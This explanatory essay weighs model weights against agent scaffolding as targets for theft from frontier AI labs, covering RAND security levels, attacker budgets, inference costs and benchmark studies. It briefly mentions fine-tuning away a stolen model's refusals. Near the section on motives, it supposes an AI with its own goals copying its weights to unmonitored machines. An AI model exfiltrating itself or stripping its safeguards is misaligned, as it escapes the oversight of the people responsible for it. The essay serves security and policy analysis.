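# Model Weights or Scaffolding: What Thieves Most Need from a Frontier AI Lab, and How Hard Each Is to Steal

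## What could be stolen from a frontier AI lab?

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that develops AI models about as capable as any in existence. These companies sell access to their strongest models over the internet but keep the models themselves secret, partly to protect their business and partly because a model with skills such as breaking into computer networks would be dangerous if someone malicious obtained it. Rival companies, criminals and foreign governments all have reasons to want what the labs keep secret.

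Discussion of that risk has centred on the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. But a modern AI product contains a good deal besides weights. Much of the rest is ordinary software, known as scaffolding or a harness, which turns the model into an agent that can carry out tasks. The lab also has the data and know-how that went into making the model. Which of these a thief would do best to steal depends on what each one is, and that is easiest to see by following a single request through a working agent.

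### One request, step by step

OpenAI offers a coding agent named Codex. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes what happens when a user gives Codex an instruction, such as to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

The instruction first reaches the scaffolding, a program on the user's computer. The scaffolding puts together a long text called the prompt, which contains standing instructions for the model, descriptions of the available tools (one runs commands on the computer, another keeps a plan), a note on which folders the agent may change, and finally the user's instruction. It sends the prompt to OpenAI's servers along with a credential, a string of characters that proves the sender's right to use the model.

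On the server, inference code, which runs the trained model, splits the text into tokens (fragments of words represented as integers) and combines them with the weights to compute new tokens, one after another. The new tokens spell out either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to run the command that prints the README file. The model only produces text, so it cannot run that command itself. The scaffolding runs it on the user's computer, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole thing back to the server. An agent might repeat this loop hundreds of times before the model produces a final answer.

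The weights stay on the server, and the user's computer handles only text. Most of the scaffolding is on the user's computer, but OpenAI's server controls one part of the prompt. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once, the server can also compress it into an encrypted item that the program on the user's computer stores and returns but cannot read. So the source code of Codex, which OpenAI publishes in full, does not include all of the scaffolding.

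### The assets inside the loop

**Weights** are a very large set of files. The leading American labs do not release theirs, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives their size as 1.56 terabytes for 2.8 trillion parameters (a parameter is one learned number). According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the weights use a compact four-bit format. At sixteen bits per number, they would fill about 5.6 terabytes.

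*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, lists five settings in which a lab may have to protect a copy of its model's weights: training, research, internal use, the service offered to the public, and the premises of any outside organisation that runs the model itself. It is harder to say how many people can access those copies. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that a lab must cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Both views suggest that the usual number at the time was well above that.

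**Inference code** is the software that runs the weights. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 with any of three existing programs on a cluster of at least 64 AI chips, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*. A lab with closed models will often have its own version, tuned to its models and hardware. Inference code is source code, so it is much smaller than the weights, and it runs on the same servers. It also has to include the model's architecture, which determines how the weights fit together. RAND points out that many more people need to know the architecture than need the weights, including researchers trying to improve the model and engineers trying to make it cheaper to run.

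**Scaffolding** is also source code, mixed with a fair amount of plain-English instructions to the model. In March 2026 Anthropic mistakenly exposed the source of Claude Code, its rival to Codex. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) put the total at nearly 2,000 files. The debugging file that caused the exposure was 59.8 megabytes, according to TechSpot. Kimi K3's weights are about 26,000 times as large. The engineers who build the product handle the source, and every customer who installs the program has a packaged copy of it. A lab may also have internal scaffolding, for example to coordinate large numbers of agents, which would stay on its own machines.

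**Credentials** are the smallest asset and the most widely held. A customer's credential is usually a line of text in a configuration file on a laptop or server, and everyone who uses the model through a program like Codex has one. Stealing it lets a thief use the model but not copy it, and the lab can cancel the credential. An employee's credentials, however, may open internal systems, including those that hold the other assets.

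### What counts as scaffolding

People in the field do not agree on what "scaffolding" means. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, published the glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) after a contributor complained that researchers at a conference had given differing explanations of "harness" and "scaffold". The glossary uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from (its instructions, its tool descriptions, and what it remembers between steps) and "harness" for the code that runs the loop. It also notes that "harness" is used for both together in products such as Claude Code and Codex. The distinction hardly matters for theft because the two usually come in one package, so "scaffolding" in the narrow sense can mean the agent software as a whole.

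The loose sense is much wider. In *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a post for the software company LangChain, Trivedy (2026) writes, "If you're not the model, you're the harness." Trivedy's list of components includes the file system the agent works in, the browser, and the sealed-off environment where it runs code. The list omits inference code, but the definition, taken literally, would include it.

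Whether thieves need weights or scaffolding more depends on which sense of "scaffolding" is meant. In the loose sense, a thief needs scaffolding because a model can't run without software, but much of this software is free to download. In the narrow sense, the answer depends on how much a lab's agent software adds to what its model could do with somebody else's, which is an open question that experiments can address.

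### The assets behind the product

Some of what a lab owns never appears in the loop. The largest item is probably **training data**. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens. At about four characters per token, a rule of thumb for English, that is roughly 130 terabytes of text, or about eighty times the size of Kimi K3's weights. The data sit in the lab's storage systems, where the teams that collect and clean them need access. But RAND observes that developers often scrape such data from public sources or buy them from commercial suppliers, so others may have much of the same material. The lab alone has its selection and cleaning of the data, plus whatever it produced or commissioned for itself.

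**Reinforcement-learning environments** are the software in which a model attempts tasks during a later stage of training, when the training program adjusts the weights according to a score. In a simple example from Hugging Face, the environment is a file system. The model issues a command that creates a file, and the environment returns the new list of files. In a coding task, the score might depend on whether the finished code passes its tests. A single environment can be tiny, and a lab's collection matters more than any one environment in it. The people who handle the collection are mainly those who write the tasks and run the training.

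*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to its report on weights, defines **algorithmic insights** as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems materially better, cheaper or easier to deploy. It sorts them by whether they concern a model's design and main training (such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data), shaping the model after that training, or running it.

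Insights range in size from a trick that can be explained in a few sentences to a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code. The same training recipe may exist as code, in an internal document and in its inventors' memories, and a thief could go after any of the three. Some insights can stay within a small team, but others have to be shared with the many engineers who need them for their work. Competitors can work out a few by watching how a product behaves.

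These categories overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count scaffolding methods among the insights about running a model, so a thief who copies an agent's source code also gets some know-how. They don't count weights or raw datasets as insights, but they note that weights can also reveal some of the techniques behind them. Still, the assets are separate enough that a company can release one without another. For Moonshot's release of Kimi K3, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) lists the weights, a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure as separate items.

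### Two kinds of bottleneck

"Bottleneck" can mean two things in this debate. The attacker's bottleneck is the missing asset that most limits what they can do. The defender's bottleneck is the point where a lab's protection is weakest relative to what is at stake. Arguments about whether weights are the bottleneck often confuse the two.

The Claude Code leak shows that the least protected asset can differ from the one a thief most needs. The weak point was the release process for the scaffolding. Anthropic accidentally included the debugging file in a routine update, and Axios quotes the company calling this "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach." The leak exposed half a million lines of source code but no weights, so the weights remained the bottleneck for any group that wanted to run Anthropic's models on its own computers without being monitored.

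How serious a weakness is also depends on what is at stake. Outside developers had reverse-engineered Claude Code before the leak, so the loss was probably modest. A much smaller gap in the protection of the weights could be more serious, even if it never led to an incident.

### Theft and sabotage

Security specialists distinguish between an asset's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Theft is a loss of confidentiality, because someone obtains a copy without permission, though the owner normally still has the original. Corrupting training data to make the model misbehave is an attack on integrity, and knocking its servers offline is an attack on availability. Both can do great harm, but they raise different questions from theft. RAND's two reports largely leave them out, as does this comparison of weights and scaffolding.

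Theft here includes more than hacking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider an employee who passes a secret to an outsider to be taking part in theft, even if the employee was authorized to see it. Accidental leaks belong to the same subject because they also expose the secret, and the lab cannot take back the copies.

### Attackers and defences by level

An asset's security depends on who is trying to steal it. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level for weights, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop it. About thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies helped RAND draw up both scales. Each class's budget is an upper limit for a single operation.

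| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Matching level, with an example of what it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 | SL1: a log of who accessed the weights |
| OC2 | Professional hacker, opportunistic | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, industrial spies, or an insider | Ten people, several months | $1 million | SL3: even authorised staff cannot read the weights directly |
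| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, one year | $10 million | SL4: hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | SL5: storage on a completely isolated network |

An OC4 operation is formidable because it can draw on everything the state has already paid for, such as hacking tools, legal cover and the power to intercept communications. Its own budget works out at only $100,000 for each person's year of work, which would barely cover salaries in many countries. RAND says that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred such operations a year.

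OC3 puts a disgruntled researcher, who may have only a badge and a login and no budget or hacking skill, in the same class as a ten-person criminal gang. RAND groups them because defending against either costs about the same, although some of the measures differ.

No level guarantees protection. RAND says a system at SL3 or SL4 can "likely" stop the corresponding class, but for SL5 it says only that a system could plausibly be claimed to stop most attacks. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach for the time being. Each level also includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

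For algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a parallel scale, ISL1 to ISL5, which uses the same five classes of attacker and builds on the security measures for weights. A lab can aim for different levels on the two scales. In their example, a company that thinks its weights are the more likely target protects them at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

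## What can a thief do with stolen weights alone?

RAND drew up security levels for weights two years before it did so for insights, both because a lab can lock up files more easily than ideas and because RAND regarded weights as the "crown jewels" of a lab's work. Sella Nevo, the weights report's lead author, defended that view in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). Nevo agreed that code, data and insights also need protection, but argued that a thief who has the weights has already overcome nearly every obstacle to obtaining a frontier model.

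### The case for weights

To produce a set of weights, a lab needs huge amounts of computing power and data, and techniques for using both well. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two of the leading models of the time. A thief who copies the weights doesn't need the computing power, data, or techniques that produced them, and also avoids paying for the talent and infrastructure that these figures leave out.

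Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. RAND estimated in 2024 that it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for about 16 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture and understand some machine learning, but Nevo called these requirements "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights.

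A copy also frees the thief from the lab's control. When customers use a model over the internet, the lab can watch for dangerous requests, block them and close accounts. It can't do any of this with a copy running on the thief's machines. The stolen model will still have been trained to refuse dangerous requests, but the thief can undo that by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples of the behaviour the thief wants.

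This point about control is the strongest part of the argument. Fine-tuning every parameter of a large model takes several times as much memory as running it, but other methods need less because they change only a small set of numbers. The lab also has considerable control over its customers. In June 2026 the US government imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), a summary of Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, reports that the company suspended access for all customers until the government lifted the restrictions. A thief with a copy of the weights could have kept using the models during the suspension.

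The training costs need updating, and newer figures mostly strengthen Nevo's case. Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the most expensive training run has grown about tenfold since GPT-4. Even that excludes most of the cost of developing a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about 10% of that went on the final training runs of models it released, and the rest paid for things like experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. Final training runs took 22.6% and 12.3% at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. These compute figures also exclude salaries, and in an earlier study by the research group Epoch AI, research staff accounted for between 29% and 49% of the cost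 of developing a model.

Stolen weights are not necessarily worth billions to the thief. Denain and Wu point out that a rival lab would not have to repeat all of OpenAI's experiments, because a follower can learn what works from the leaders and might match their results for a fraction of the cost. A criminal gang would never have trained a frontier model at any price, so it cares about what the model can do more than the money saved on developing it.

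### Working out an unknown architecture

A weights file consists of tensors, which are blocks of numbers. The file usually gives the size of each tensor and often a descriptive name, so an engineer can work out how many layers the model has and roughly what each part does. But to reproduce the calculation, the engineer also has to know which mathematical function the software applies at each step, the order of the steps, and the values of various constants.

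In *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a user of the forum LessWrong asked whether someone with only the weights of an unreleased model would end up with an "inferior bizarro model". One commenter suggested that a thief who lacked only a single standard function could try each candidate and see which tested best, though a frontier model has too many tensors for trial and error to recover the whole design. Another guessed that the job would take "anywhere between many person-months and millions of person-years", depending on how much of the architecture was new. That commenter gave the example of Gemma, a Google model with downloadable weights. Engineers had a faulty version of the code and a paper describing the model, but getting it to run properly still took a fair amount of work.

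That range is too wide to be a very useful estimate. The low end probably applies to a model whose design is a variation on a published one. At the high end, the thief would in effect be redoing the lab's research.

The better reply in *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* is that the scenario is unrealistic, because anyone who can reach the weights can very likely take some of the code as well. This is convincing if the thief breaks into a server that runs the model, since the inference code has to be there too, but less so if the thief takes a stored copy, such as a backup or a mid-training snapshot. For most thefts, though, an unknown architecture is likely to delay the thief and perhaps require a second theft.

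Once the thief knows the architecture, the remaining software is a smaller problem. Engineers who have run large open models can adapt one of the free inference programs. The adapted program will probably be slower than the lab's own, which makes each token more expensive but leaves the model usable.

### One copy, a thousand agents or a million users

While a model runs, its weights normally sit in the memory of the AI chips. They take up the number of parameters times the number of bytes per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each needs 1 terabyte. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip when RAND was writing in 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory. A typical server has eight of them, or 640 gigabytes, so the thief would need two servers. Nvidia's newer B300 has 288 gigabytes, which gives an eight-chip server about 2.3 terabytes, enough to hold the whole model. Kimi K3,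 whose weights take up 1.56 terabytes, would also fit.

The server uses the spare memory to store intermediate results for every conversation in progress, and an agent's conversation can be very long. This is presumably part of why Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3. A company with paying customers needs to handle many conversations at once and answer quickly, but a thief with a single project can put up with a slow model.

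Running one copy is fairly inexpensive. Denain and Wu assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same amount of memory. At that price, the sixteen chips needed for the trillion-parameter model would cost between $210,000 and $420,000 a year. RAND puts the budget of an OC3 operation, the class that includes criminal gangs, at $1 million.

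If each copy of the model, on its sixteen chips, can serve fifty agents at once, a thief would need twenty copies on 320 chips to run a thousand agents. The figure of fifty is only illustrative, and the true number depends heavily on how long the agents' conversations are. Those 320 chips would cost roughly $4 million to $8 million a year, which is more than most criminals could spend but less than the $10 million that RAND allows for a standard operation by a leading state.

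Nevo's description of the cost of inference as "negligible" no longer applies at commercial scale. Epoch AI estimates from press reports of Anthropic's finances that the company spent $2.7 billion on compute for inference in 2025, about two-thirds of the $4.1 billion it spent on compute for research and development. Costs have since risen steeply, and Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's data centres have the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. That is more than 100,000 times the sixteen chips in the example, although OpenAI also uses its chips for research.

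A thief who wanted to compete at that scale would have to find chips in a tight market. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the number of tokens the world can produce is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the industry is not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies expect to invest nearly $700 billion this year. Stolen weights don't relieve this shortage, so chips would be the main constraint on a thief who wanted to serve millions of users, though they would hardly matter to one who wanted to run a single copy in secret.

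### Selling the model, or learning from it

If the thief can't serve many customers, one of the obvious motives for theft looks weak. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists the reasons an attacker might have. Banerjee dictated the list in seven minutes and polished it for an hour, but it is useful for separating motives that require very different things from the stolen model.

A thief would do badly selling access to the stolen model. A state such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. Banerjee allows an exception for an unreleased model that performs unusually well for its price, but the victim could respond by releasing its own best model, and would then win on cost. Selling openly also exposes the thief, because a developer can train a model to react to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on a suspicious rival product.

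The argument is weaker for a thief that has its own chips or whose home market the American labs don't serve. A thief could also sell the model's abilities without serving the model itself. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, argues that Chinese companies could use a stolen model for distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. The new model could be much smaller, so it would need fewer chips and could undercut the American original. DeepSeek has already used distillation to transfer reasoning abilities from its large R1 model to smaller ones. A distilled model usually loses some ability, but it could still be good enough to sell.

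A thief could also try to sell the weights themselves. Banerjee estimates that another government might pay more than $100 million for them, but he doubts there is much of a market. If models that anyone can download are only a couple of months behind the frontier, a buyer gains little by paying for a stolen one.

Banerjee also expects a thief to learn little about how to build the next model, because he thinks the weights reveal the architecture "but not much else". He may be too confident about the architecture, which Nevo thought a thief could not always infer in full. He may also slightly underestimate what else a thief could learn, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can expose some of the innovations behind them. Still, while the weights let a thief use a frontier model, they don't include the training code or a record of the experiments that failed.

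Secrets that the model has itself learned are an exception. If OpenAI trained a model on its internal documents, or if the model kept learning while employees used it, some of the company's research might end up in the weights, and a thief could get at it by asking the model questions. One reader objected in a comment that today's frontier models don't reveal the techniques used to train them, and that their training data probably doesn't include those techniques. That seems right for a model meant for the public. A model that a lab has trained on its own code to help its researchers could reveal some of them, but the thief would have to test its answers, because models can invent plausible details.

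The remaining motives on Banerjee's list don't depend on customers. An attacker might remove the model's refusals and use it for mass surveillance or to develop weapons. Activists might publish the weights because they believe AI should be open to all, though a government probably wouldn't, since that would mean admitting to the theft. The thief might also be the model itself, if an AI with its own goals copied itself to machines that nobody was monitoring, though it would need chips as any other thief would.

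### How quickly stolen weights lose value

Labs release new models every few months, so a stolen one soon stops being the best. It still gives the thief an advantage until the thief can get an equally good one without stealing, such as by downloading it or developing it through their own research.

A stolen model can become replaceable quickly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* cites a finding that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that rate continued, matching a model that cost $500 million in compute to train would cost about $180 million a year later and about $60 million after two years, even if chips became no cheaper. *Small models, big threats* (2026) used benchmark results for more than 5,000 downloadable models and found that the model size needed for a competitive score had fallen more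 than tenfold in a year. These figures probably exaggerate how fast a frontier model becomes replaceable, because a benchmark score is easier to match than the ability to do long and unfamiliar tasks. Still, they suggest that it happens within months or a year or two.

When Rodriguez and Harris raised this objection, Nevo answered that it depends on the purpose. If the worry is which country has the best AI, the next generation of models does reduce the value of the last one, though Nevo thought a theft might still put the attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. "Years" looks too long for China, since experts cited in The Cipher Brief's article estimated in 2025 that it was seven to ten months behind the United States. Countries without strong AI companies may be further behind, but they can also download Chinese models.

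Nevo said that if the worry is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, it makes little difference that the lab has a better one a few months later. A model that can help a terrorist make a biological weapon can still do so after its successor comes out. This argument holds only until a downloadable model can give the same help, because the stolen copy then adds no further danger. The stolen model's value for hacking may also fall faster than its value for biology, since defenders with newer models can find and fix the flaws it would have exploited.

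A thief can also steal more than once. Nevo described the SolarWinds hack, in which a group linked to Russian intelligence had access to its victims' networks for about 14 months before anyone noticed. An attacker with similar access to a lab could copy each new model as it appeared, so it would matter much less that any one model soon becomes outdated. But a lab that discovered the theft would tighten its security. Banerjee thinks an attacker might therefore get only one chance, but would not be surprised if there were many.

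### Models the lab has not released

Labs usually have models that the public can't use, because they are still testing them or keep them for their own staff. These are more attractive than released models because a thief can't get the same abilities by opening an account. They are also newer, so they should take longer to go out of date. The Cipher Brief considers them the main risk to American interests. It argues that China could use them for military purposes and to find unknown flaws in software, and that models designed to automate AI research could help Chinese developers build the next generation.

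Banerjee emphasizes that last use most. Suppose a future OpenAI model, which Banerjee calls GPT-8, made the company's AI research five times as fast. A country that stole the model could speed up its own research and might overtake the United States. The model would still become outdated quickly, but this would matter less because the thief could use it to develop its successor. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model that offers no such help with research may be worth less.

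Unreleased models are also the most likely to cause trouble for a thief who has only the weights. Nobody outside the lab has studied them, and their architecture is more likely to be unfamiliar. If the thief steals a model before the lab has finished training it, the model may also be bad at following instructions or working as an agent, and the thief would have to complete the training.

A fivefold gain at OpenAI also might not be a fivefold gain elsewhere. Automated researchers and their experiments both need chips. A country with a tenth of OpenAI's compute would have to divide it between the two, and might generate far more ideas than it could test. A stolen research model would therefore be most useful to a thief that already has a large AI industry, and such a thief is also the most likely to have a good model of its own soon.

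## How much does scaffolding add, and does anyone need to steal it?

If a lab's scaffolding accounts for much of what its products can do, stolen weights alone will perform worse than the thief hoped, and someone with only the scaffolding might do surprisingly well with a free model. If it adds little, a thief who has the weights can run them with a free agent program. Researchers have run many experiments since 2025 on how much scaffolding adds, mostly to find out whether benchmark scores reflect the model or the software around it.

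### Separating the model from the scaffolding

A fair test runs the same model in two scaffolds, then two models in the same scaffold, so that only one thing changes at a time. Published scores rarely allow this comparison, because a company usually reports its newest model in its newest scaffolding. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least a two-by-two design, in which two models each run in two scaffolds with the same tasks, computing environment, scoring program and stopping rules.

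Public results for Terminal-Bench 2.0 come fairly close to this. The benchmark has 89 agent tasks in a computer terminal, from compiling software to breaking ciphers, and each agent attempts every task five times. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports the scores below for two OpenAI models. Terminus 2 is a plain scaffold the benchmark's creators use as a reference. Codex has more elaborate instructions, and OpenAI has tuned it to its own models.

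| | Terminus 2 (plain) | Codex (elaborate) | Gain from scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (older) | 35.2% | 49.6% | 14.4 points |
| GPT-5.2 (newer) | 54.0% | 62.9% | 8.9 points |
| Gain from model | 18.8 points | 13.3 points | 27.7 points for both |

The model and the scaffold both have large effects, but the model's is larger in either scaffold. The older model in Codex still scores below the newer one in Terminus 2. Switching from Terminus 2 to Codex adds 14.4 points to the older model's score but only 8.9 to the newer one's. As a result, upgrading both adds 27.7 points, less than the sum of the 14.4 from changing only the scaffold and the 18.8 from changing only the model. Perhaps the newer model already does some of what Codex helped the older one to do. The evidence for that is weak, since each score has a standard error of roughly two points and the gap between 14.4 and 8.9 could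 be chance. Different teams may also have used different settings.

Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled test with three models in three scaffolds, using 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. In each problem, an agent has to fix a real fault in an open-source Python project, and it passes if the fix satisfies the project's hidden tests. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models with downloadable weights, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. The minimal scaffold did nothing when a tool call failed. The middle one retried failed calls and compressed the model's history. The full one also had the model check each step, detected when it was stuck in a loop, and could return it to an earlier state.

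Moving from the minimal to the full scaffold raised GLM-5.1's score from 52.5% to 65.5%, Kimi K2.6's from 52.0% to 60.5%, and GPT-5.4's from 55.0% to 63.5%. Within any one scaffold, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart. Each score averages two runs, so chance could easily shift it by about three points, which is enough to change the models' order but not to explain GLM-5.1's 13-point gain.

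The benchmark *DeltaScience* (2026) found something similar for scientific problems. With a model called HY4, switching from one scaffold to another added 11.0 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 15.4). Changing the model within a scaffold changed the score by only 5 or 6 points. Excluding runs that hit the time limit reduced the 11-point gain to 8.6.

### When the model matters more

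These results don't show that scaffolding generally matters more than the model. Zhang and colleagues chose their three models because they were nearly tied on a leaderboard, so the differences between them were bound to be small. The minimal scaffold was also deliberately poor.

The result reverses with a wider range of models. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 143 runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, covering 55 models and 45 scaffolds. It treats an agent's ability as the sum of a part for the model, a part for the scaffold, and a part for how well that particular pair works together. Differences between models accounted for 88% of the variance in ability (uncertainty interval 82% to 93%), scaffolds for 8% (4% to 14%), and the pairing for 4% (2% to 6%).

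Bulut got similar shares (81%, 14% and 5%) from SWE-bench Verified. But only 35 of the 166 runs there allowed a proper comparison, and the interval for scaffolds ran from 2% to 39%. Most of the other runs used a model that appeared in just one scaffold, so the model's effect could not be separated from the scaffold's.

A better scaffold can help noticeably even though scaffolding accounts for only 8% of the variance. Suppose an average agent has a 50% chance of completing a task. Bulut's Terminal-Bench estimates imply that a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise the chance to about 62%, while a model one standard deviation better would raise it to about 82%.

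Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar ability, so the two studies are compatible. Which one applies to a thief depends on how close the best free model comes to the stolen one. Better scaffolding could make up for a small difference in ability, but probably not a large one.

### Testing the labs' own products

None of this isolates what a thief would gain from a lab's agent software. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) comes closer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. It normally uses two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose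 actions, and others rate the proposals.

METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, both running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe, both running GPT-5. It resampled the results many times to gauge the uncertainty. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

The test may understate what the products can do, because labs design them for a user who checks in from time to time, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a task by offering more help, though no user was there to reply, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a plan that had turned out badly. METR also worried that Claude Code might need more tokens, but quadrupling the budget to 32 million barely changed the result. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 meant for Codex, but thought it unlikely that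 using this model would have more than doubled the time horizon.

Even if stolen scaffolding doubled a model's time horizon, the thief would gain only about as much as by waiting four months for better models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the time horizon of new models has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

### Will scaffolding matter less as models improve?

Developers of early agents wrote software to make the model plan its work, track its progress and correct malformed commands. Labs now train models to do much of this themselves. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that leads to success, so skills such as planning and checking become part of the weights, and scaffolding that still enforces them becomes redundant or even a hindrance. Zhang and colleagues cite the software company Vercel, which cut one agent's tools from fifteen to two and saw its success rate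 rise from 80% to 100%.

The survey's figures for SWE-bench Verified fit this account. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. With the much newer Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python, scored 76.8%, while OpenHands, a far larger system, scored 77.6%. The gap may have narrowed partly because of the benchmark, since scaffolding has less room to help when the model already solves most of the tasks.

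Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows less sign of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the newer models in the survey, scored between 59.4% and 80.2% depending on the scaffold. Among the 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds, the median gap between best and worst scores was 13.6 points. These figures compare the best and worst results from competing teams, so a typical change of scaffold would make less difference.

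Zhang and colleagues think better models will still need scaffolding. A model receives only what the scaffolding puts in its prompt, so recovering from an error depends partly on that software, however capable the model is. They add that Anthropic has redesigned parts of Claude Code, rather than removing them, as its models improved. This is a good argument that agents will always need some scaffolding, but it doesn't show that the scaffolding has to be hard to write, and thieves don't need to steal what they can easily write themselves.

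Large teams of agents are the most likely exception. A single agent can keep its plan in its own prompt, but with a thousand agents, software has to divide the work, decide which agents see which results, and reconcile conflicting changes. If each of those thousand agents has a 1% chance of reporting a false result, about ten false results will enter the shared records, and other agents will build on them unless something catches them. A model can manage the team, but it still needs a system that brings it the right information.

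The tests so far involve only small teams, so they are weak evidence about a thousand agents, and their results are mixed. In METR's preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better with Triframe's group of advisers and raters, but Opus 4.5 did better with the bare loop. Zhang and colleagues report that adding one agent that searches the code raised scores on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, by about two points.

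### Scaffolding a thief can get for free

Some labs give away the source code of their agents, as Google does with Gemini CLI and OpenAI does with Codex. The Chinese company Alibaba legally used Google's code as the starting point for its own agent, Qwen Code, and extended it. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a study of five coding agents, found that Qwen Code now has the most comprehensive system of hooks (points where users can insert their own commands) of the five.

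Anthropic keeps the source of Claude Code private, but every customer has a packaged copy, and outside developers had reverse-engineered the program before its source leaked. The only parts outsiders can't get are those that stay on Anthropic's servers.

Independent developers have built alternatives too. The most popular is probably OpenCode, which launched in June 2025. AI Central's *Escape Velocity* reports that it has grown to 7.5 million monthly users and that another coding tool, Kilo Code, has been rebuilt on top of it. The basic design of a harness is also public. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) proposes four elements that any agent harness must have, and finds all four in each of the six systems it examines, including Claude Code and Codex.

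It is harder to say whether the free versions are as good. The survey compares the best open scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified with the scores that labs report from their private ones. Opus 4.5 scored 77.6% in OpenHands and 80.9% in Anthropic's own tests, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.2% with an open scaffold and 76.2% in Google's reported results. The survey attributes the difference to scaffolding, including generating several solutions and choosing the best. By this measure, stealing a lab's scaffolding would gain a thief two or three percentage points.

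Other benchmarks give very different results. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to Zhang and colleagues. But on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Code scored lowest of the surveyed scaffolds with Opus 4.6, at 58.0%. Terminus 2 got 62.9% from the same model, and the best scaffold got 76.4%. Google's Gemini CLI also came last for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A lab's own scaffold is evidently not always the best one for its model, so a thief might do better with another.

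### Having a model write the scaffolding

The scaffold that scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6 was largely the work of an AI. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent reads the code of earlier scaffolds and the records of how they performed, then proposes a new version. The system tests that version, adds the results to the records and repeats the process. The resulting scaffold narrowly beat the hand-designed Terminus-KIRA, which scored 74.7%. With Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, the Meta-Harness scaffold scored 37.6%, about two points more than the next-best agent.

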